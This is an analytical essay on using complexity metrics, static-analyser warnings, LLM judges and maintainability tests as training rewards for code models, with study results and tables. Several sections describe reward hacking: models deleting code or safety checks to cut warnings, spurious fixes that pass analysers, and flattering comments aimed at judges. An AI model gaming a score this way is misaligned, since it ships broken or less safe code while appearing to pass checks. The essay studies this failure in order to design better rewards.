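Other experiments were less favourable to metrics. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, using 50 Java snippets and 63 participants. Only one metric correlated even weakly with the time participants took (0.11), and eight correlated weakly with their ratings (−0.13 at the strongest). Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that combinations of metrics had a small but significant link with understanding. They thought a useful measure was possible with more data. Models trained on people's readability ratings are one attempt at such a measure, but Kadam cites a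 test in which their scores had only limited agreement with developers' ratings of AI-written Java.

Peitek and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 students as they worked out the output of 12 short Java programs, and used the drop in activity in certain brain areas as a sign of concentration. Higher Halstead values went with more concentration, while higher cyclomatic complexity went with less. Lines of code had the weakest correlation with concentration, which counts against the view that every metric works only through size. But with 12 programs, these correlations could easily be chance, and the researchers warned that they might not be statistically significant.

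Whether complexity metrics correlate with understanding also depends on the kind of understanding tested. When Kasto and Whalley analysed a first-year programming exam, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with how well students traced a program's steps by hand, but neither correlated significantly with how well they explained what a program was for.

### Cheaper testing and changes

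Complexity metrics can predict which functions will need the most maintenance, but much of their predictive power again comes from size, since long functions score worse and also contain more code to change.

The metric was also supposed to reflect testing effort. The ticket-price function in the previous section went from a complexity of 4 to 1 when a table replaced its branches. But Shepperd cites an argument by Humphreys that this kind of rewrite keeps the same boundary conditions, so the code still needs about as much testing.

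The metrics can also conflict. Kadam notes that in one set of experiments on maintainable code, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions.

### Human and AI code compared

Kadam cites two recent studies as evidence that complexity metrics provide little information about AI-written code. In the larger study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 open-source projects. They had three families of models write each function from its description, which gave 787,562 sets of matching functions.

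The AI versions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), the earlier conference paper, reports an average complexity of 3.48 for human-written Java functions and between 1.83 and 2.35 for the models' functions. Shorter code automatically scores better on the Maintainability Index, so the AI code looked easier to maintain. Improta and colleagues attribute the better scores to compactness rather than better engineering, because the compact code often lacked checks or contained unused parameters and hardcoded values.

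They then asked whether complexity predicted defects, by which they mean warnings from static analysers. These are the correlations for human-written Java.

| Metric | Before adjusting for lines | After adjusting for lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about +0.49 | +0.13 |
| Nesting depth | about +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about +0.49 | +0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

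The number of lines alone had a correlation of +0.55. By the partial-correlation formula, a correlation of about 0.76 between complexity and lines would be enough to reduce complexity's correlation from 0.49 to 0.13 after adjusting for lines. The correlation fell similarly for human code in Python and C. For security warnings, no metric had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language.

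Even the small remainder may overstate how well complexity metrics predict code quality, because some of the Java analyser's warnings are themselves based on complexity. Warnings for high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity made up about 14% of all warnings on the human code.

In one case, Python programs written by DeepSeek-Coder, a better Maintainability Index was associated with more warnings about the design of functions and classes rather than fewer (adjusted correlation +0.49). The model tended to add small classes that did almost nothing, which are simple by any metric but still trigger warnings. Improta and colleagues caution that this is one model's habit and not a general rule.

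Warnings are an imperfect measure of defects, and nobody tested whether the nearly 800,000 human functions or their AI counterparts worked. The models studied are also old. When the team gave 600 particularly error-prone tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. Its code received 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human code. The finding that AI code is half as long therefore doesn't hold for every model, though this small test didn't repeat the analysis of complexity and warnings.

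It also doesn't hold for every task. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI solutions to 200 contest problems. In Python, every model wrote code with higher cyclomatic complexity than the human solutions, yet most of the models' code scored as easier to maintain on the Maintainability Index. A designer could therefore conclude that training had made code better or worse, depending on the metric. The paper also gives a version of the index that adds up to 50 points for comments. A comment ratio of 0.2 adds about 32 points, as much as removing nearly 140 decisions would add.

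### Correct code and simple code

The other study Kadam cites, *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026), tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 on 85 short C# tasks each. It found a correlation of only 0.075 between correctness and a composite quality score.

This result looks less decisive in the original paper. Only 16 of the 340 solutions failed any test, so correctness varied too little to show much about how it relates to anything else. Correctness is also one of the five parts of the quality score, which should raise the correlation. GPT-4's failed solutions scored far below its successful ones, while Gemini's two failures scored above its average. Ghalandarian and colleagues say the result may not carry over to other languages or kinds of task.

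A low correlation with correctness wouldn't settle the dispute. Supporters of a quality bonus could also cite it, because a score that closely tracked correctness would add little to the tests. But they would still need to show that the score measures something else worth having.

Differences between models give a more direct reason to be wary of rewarding simplicity. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), the model with the best structural quality score solved only 0.7% of the tasks, the lowest share of any model. *Beyond Functional Correctness* found that the more accurate models often wrote code with higher average complexity. Stronger models may handle more cases, each of which takes a branch, so this doesn't mean that complexity makes code correct.

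Simple code can also be inefficient. In the C# experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simplest programs, with an average complexity of 2.47 compared with 5.16 for GPT-4, but those programs used the most memory. On one task, its program took about 2,500 times as long as the next slowest.

### Why a useful warning can be a poor reward

A reviewer who sees a complexity warning can read the function and decide that it's fine. McCabe allowed exceptions to his limit of 10, notably for functions that choose between many cases. A warning only has to point to troublesome code more often than chance would, and it can do that even if the length of the functions, rather than their complexity, causes the trouble.

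Training has no reviewer to make exceptions, so it reinforces any change that lowers the complexity score, including changes that leave the code no better. Shape of Code's *McCabe’s cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) compares lowering the score this way to accounting fraud. The correlations in the validity studies come from code written by people who mostly weren't trying to lower a metric, and may not hold once a model is rewarded for lowering it.

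Here is a function that calculates an average:

```python
def mean(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return sum(items) / len(items)
```

A function whose only branch is a check for an empty list has a cyclomatic complexity of 2. Deleting the check lowers the complexity to 1 and shortens the function, so its Maintainability Index also improves, but the function now crashes on an empty list. If no test includes one, the shorter version still passes the tests and earns a larger bonus. Complexity metrics don't distinguish necessary branches from unnecessary ones, and Improta and colleagues recommend rewarding error handling and secure defaults during training, as well as correctness and brevity.

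GRPO compares programs written for the same task, whereas Muñoz Barón and colleagues correlated scores across all the snippets in an experiment, whether or not they did the same job. Some tasks need more complicated code than others. Ghalandarian and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between the complexity of different models' solutions to the same tasks. Comparing programs within a task removes this influence, which is an advantage for a reward. But it also means that the correlation of 0.54 with reading time doesn't show how much faster people would read the simpler of two solutions to one problem.

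A designer could make the reward work more like a warning by penalising only complexity above some limit. With a limit of 15, removing the check from `mean` would not increase the reward. But Muñoz Barón and colleagues found no basis for any particular limit, so the designer would have to choose one by judgement. The designer could also set a minimum size. In the benchmark that Improta and colleagues built from their data, code counts as clean only if its functions average at least 10% of the human version's length or Halstead volume. This excludes nearly empty programs, but a program that leaves out one important check would still pass.

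## Do gains on a quality score carry over to other measures?

A model trained to avoid an analyser's warnings will usually produce fewer of them, so a lower count is weak evidence that the code is better. A stronger test, which few researchers run, uses a measure that was not used in training. Robeyns and Aitchison ran one by asking people to compare programs without telling them which model had written each one.

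Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving code written by language models, covering July 2021 to October 2026. The studies aimed to improve maintainability (including readability), speed or security. Only 70 of them, including 15 of the 124 studies of training methods, measured a quality other than the one they aimed to improve. Of all the methods reviewed, 76% improved the intended quality, but for 29% of those successes the study didn't report the effect on correctness.

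Kadam, the review's only author, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen titles, decide which studies qualified and extract their findings, then reviewed its decisions. A second person recoded samples without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on 91% of titles and abstracts, 80% of full texts and 79% of the judgements about whether a method helped or harmed. Kadam couldn't obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports. The exact figures may therefore be off, but independent checks would still be uncommon unless the errors were very large.

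### Training and sampling on equal budgets

Kadam then tested ten methods on four models, using best-of-n sampling as the baseline. Best-of-n sampling draws n programs, discards those that fail the tests shown in the task description, and keeps the remaining program with the lowest weighted count of analyser warnings. This baseline matters because many methods call the model several times, and extra attempts alone can improve the result. The main comparison allowed four calls per task.

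Four of the ten methods try to reduce the warnings directly:

- **Analyser loop.** The model sees up to three warnings at a time and revises its program. The software keeps a revision only if it passes the visible tests and has fewer warnings. The model's weights don't change.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate programs that pass the tests without warnings.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The model learns from pairs of passing programs to prefer the one with fewer warnings.
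- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO trains the model with a reward that combines passing the tests with having no warnings.

Kadam trained only two models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. Each trained model also drew four programs per task and kept one in the same way, so the comparison measures what training adds beyond sampling. The table gives warnings per 1,000 lines. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated maintainability from 1 to 5, with a correction for length.

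| Method | 31B: warnings | 31B: Cognitive Complexity | 31B: judge | 26B: warnings | 26B: Cognitive Complexity | 26B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 3.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 4.37 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 4.19 |
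| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the warnings that best-of-four sampling left, but most other measures showed no clear improvement. Complexity fell slightly on both models, but by less than the margin of error, and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks showed no clear change. The judge's score rose clearly on the 26B model, by 0.17, but hardly changed on the 31B model. Kadam concludes that training beat sampling only on the analysers' own counts, which is slightly too strong given the 26B model's gain in judge score.

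The analyser loop removed nearly half of the remaining warnings, but the judge rated its code 0.17 to 0.54 points below best-of-four on all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it clearly lower on three of the four. The first judge still rated the loop's code above a single unaided attempt on three models, so the loop didn't generally make the code worse.

Kadam and a colleague saw little difference when they rated a sample of 440 programs from 1 to 5. Compared with best-of-four, the loop averaged 0.14 points lower and reinforcement learning 0.07 higher, both well inside the margin of about 0.26. If Kadam spread the sample evenly, it included only about 20 programs for each training method, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

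Analyser warnings were still somewhat useful as a guide. Choosing the best of four attempts, rather than taking a single one, raised the judge's score on every model, by 0.31 to 0.74 points. Some of that gain probably came from the visible tests, but some may have come from choosing programs with fewer warnings. Across the rated sample, programs with more warnings also got much lower ratings from Kadam (a rank correlation of −0.81). However, a score can track people's ratings closely across a mixed set of programs and still be weak evidence that removing one more warning helps.

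The effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the 31B model's pass@1 was 88.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.1% for a single attempt before training. Kadam suggests that the score may have fallen because the model had seen HumanEval+ during its original training, or because a model scoring 96% has more room to fall than to rise. The 26B model's pass@1 rose from 89.2% to 92.9%, which is within the margin of error. On contest problems published after both models' training data ended, neither model's score clearly changed, although a loss of less than about six points could have gone undetected.

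These results look less favourable to a quality bonus than Robeyns and Aitchison's, whose reviewers preferred code from the model trained with the bonus in nearly four out of five pairs. However, Robeyns and Aitchison compared that model with one trained without the bonus, while Kadam compared training with picking the cleanest of four programs. Reviewers can also consistently prefer code that is only slightly better, so their preferences don't show how large the difference is.

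### Sixty-six published methods

Kadam also ran 66 published methods on Gemma 4 31B. On its main target, only one beat best-of-n beyond the 95% interval, while 22 did clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would be expected to produce about two wins in that many comparisons. The winner, CodeChain, has a model revise its own programs around reusable parts and uses no reinforcement learning.

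Ten of the 66 were training methods. Kadam's original selection rule picked no reinforcement learning methods, so Kadam changed it to include three, PurpCode, SecCoderX and Afterburner, which aim to improve security or speed. Seven of the ten improved every target measure over a single attempt, three did so over best-of-two, and none did so over best-of-n with about four programs per task. Most of the trained models wrote only one program per task, so the four-program baseline used about four times as much computation after training. The comparison shows that sampling is hard to beat, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning with a bonus for clean code. The experiment with the two Gemma models provides more direct evidence.

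The same gap between a convenient score and a more direct one appeared for security and speed. Of the 29 security methods, 23 triggered fewer detector warnings than best-of-n, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed security tests. All 22 speed methods beat a single attempt on running time, but only nine improved a score based on processor instruction counts. Kadam prefers instruction counts because they varied by 0.03% between runs in one study, compared with 12% for running time.

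### How code loses its warnings

The simplest way to remove warnings is to remove code, and REAL's early models did this under reinforcement learning. Kadam mentions a system that gave a model feedback on its code and produced nearly empty output with a perfect Maintainability Index, so the problem doesn't depend on how the score reaches the model.

Code can also pass the analyser's checks without fixing the fault. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) tested CORE, in which one model proposes revisions, analysers check them and a second model ranks the ones that pass. The first model sometimes produced spurious fixes that passed the checks. Kadam reports that human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, the analyser used for Python.

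Static analysers are especially poor at detecting when code has been removed. In another study that Kadam cites, a model revised programs repeatedly, and requiring each revision to pass static analysis raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules didn't detect that the model had removed safety checks.

Penalties for warnings can also shorten code without emptying it, as happened when Skopin and Kotelnikov trained small models with static-analysis penalties alone. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that every line has a 5% chance of a warning. A 20-line program then averages one warning and a 10-line program averages half of one, so halving the program's length reduces warnings as much as fixing half of them. Adding unit tests to the reward reduced this shortening and raised pass@1 by up to 13 percentage points.

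Skopin and Kotelnikov recommend tracking program length, the severity of warnings and the types of runtime error during training, because pass@1 alone can miss such shifts. Kadam notes that GRPO tends to lengthen a model's responses, especially wrong ones, and that language-model judges often give longer text higher scores. Replacing an analyser with a judge could therefore turn a bias towards short code into a bias towards long code. The same tracking would also catch this problem, and it takes almost no extra effort.

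### Language models as judges

A language model can assess things that most analysers can't, such as whether a function's name describes what it does. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as judges on 656 pieces of code that people had already rated. The correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and zero for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. For Java, an older model based on measurable features of the code did slightly better, at 0.31.

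The judges also rated more of the code as readable than people did (65% versus 44%). A bias that raised every score equally would cancel out under GRPO, but the judge must still rank the programs in a group correctly, and for Python these scores provided almost no information about ranking.

Part of the problem is that people disagree too. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) notes that an individual's ratings typically correlate at only about 0.5 with the average rating. The judges were also weak by current standards. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six of the ten had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

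Kadam's newer judge did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings. However, the programs came from models of very different ability, which probably made them easier to rank than programs that one model wrote for one task. When the differences are small, people may not agree on the order either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) accounts for this by sorting code by how much its human raters agreed before comparing their ratings with a judge's.

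A judge's scores can also vary between runs on the same program. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found such variation in 9% to 15% of cases. Suppose 16 programs are equally readable, and the judge gives one of them a 5 by chance and the rest a 4. GRPO would assign that program an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only correct program in its group. Averaging several ratings would reduce the noise but take several times as much compute.

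That cost is already much higher than an analyser's, which Ouyang and colleagues class as a cheap source of rewards. Rating each program once in a training run like Li and colleagues' would take nearly 800,000 model calls. The ratings would cost roughly $3,700 at the average price in Kadam's experiments, about half a cent per call. A designer could save money by rating only programs that pass the tests, since a gated bonus doesn't need a score for the others.

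The policy can also exploit a judge's preferences. Kadam cites a study in which every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to add reassuring comments to mediocre code. Correcting for length would discourage padding, but a short flattering comment could still raise the score.

### Learned readability models

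A reward model trained on human ratings can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge and so need less compute to run. The model that scored 0.31 for Java, developed by Scalabrino and colleagues, uses features such as the code's vocabulary and structure. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* tested it and similar models on 120 AI-written Java methods that developers had rated. Despite the limited agreement overall, Scalabrino's model correlated moderately with the ratings. The paper suggests that it might have some value as a training objective but recommends refining such models first.

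The available ratings limit how much a better reward model could help. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the ratings it examined were self-contradictory. A reward model trained on such data learns the inconsistencies along with the preferences. Collecting cleaner ratings takes people's time, and designers may need new ratings as training changes the kind of code the policy writes.

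If a reward model relies on surface features, a policy can learn to produce those features, for example by adding blank lines or splitting long lines. *Back to the Future* (2026) deliberately makes code harder to read and checks whether the score falls, which is a useful test for readability models in general. A model meant as a reward should also give the same score after harmless cosmetic edits.

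### How well code survives later changes

Maintainable code is easy to change, so the most direct way to measure maintainability is to change the code. In *MaintainCoder* (2025), one model writes a program for a task. A second, fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then modifies the program to meet four kinds of new requirement, including extensions and better error handling. The paper measures how often the modified program passes its tests, how many lines changed, and how similar the two versions are in structure.

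Testing code under changed requirements can reveal problems that static scores miss. According to Kadam, some systems in the *MaintainCoder* experiments scored well on the Maintainability Index, but their correctness fell when the requirements changed.

Using the method as a reward would take a great deal of computation. *MaintainCoder* reports pass@k for up to five attempts, so testing four changes takes at least 20 new programs for each original. At 1,024 originals per weight update, as in Li and colleagues' runs, that is more than 20,000 extra programs to generate and test per update. Making one attempt at one randomly chosen change per original would cut this to about 1,000 but make the reward noisier. Someone also has to write the new requirements and their tests.

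The usefulness of the reward also depends on the second model. A model strong enough to rewrite any program from scratch will succeed whatever the original looks like, and one that is too weak will nearly always fail, so either way every original gets the same or nearly the same reward. With a model of intermediate strength, the policy could still learn to write code that suits that particular model but not human programmers.

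Rewarding small changes would encourage the policy to pad its programs, because changing ten lines alters 20% of a 50-line program but only 5% of a 200-line one. Rewarding correctness after the change avoids this problem, and deleting useful code would no longer raise the reward if the new tests still depended on it. But if the same kinds of change keep coming up, the policy could learn to prepare for them by adding options that nobody asked for, so the new requirements would need to be hidden and varied.

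*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making agents extend their own code, so that their earlier design decisions affect later work. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, and the agent has to build on its earlier code at each one. None of the 15 agents tested solved a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Kadam reports that the structure of the code deteriorated over time in 77% of the runs. Asking for better code improved its initial quality but didn't slow the decline.

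Training on such sequences could reward early designs that make later work easier, which a test of the first version can't do. But each rollout would cover several rounds of development, and models pass so few checkpoints that a binary reward for finishing the whole problem would almost always be zero. Partial credit for each checkpoint would help, although standard GRPO would still give every token in the rollout the same advantage, whether it came from the design decision that caused problems or from a later attempt to fix them.

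Later changes take much less compute when they are used only to check a finished model. Testing 400 programs with four changes each and five attempts per change requires 8,000 new programs, fewer than *MaintainCoder*'s full procedure would need for a single weight update. The policy also cannot learn to exploit the results, because it never trains on them.
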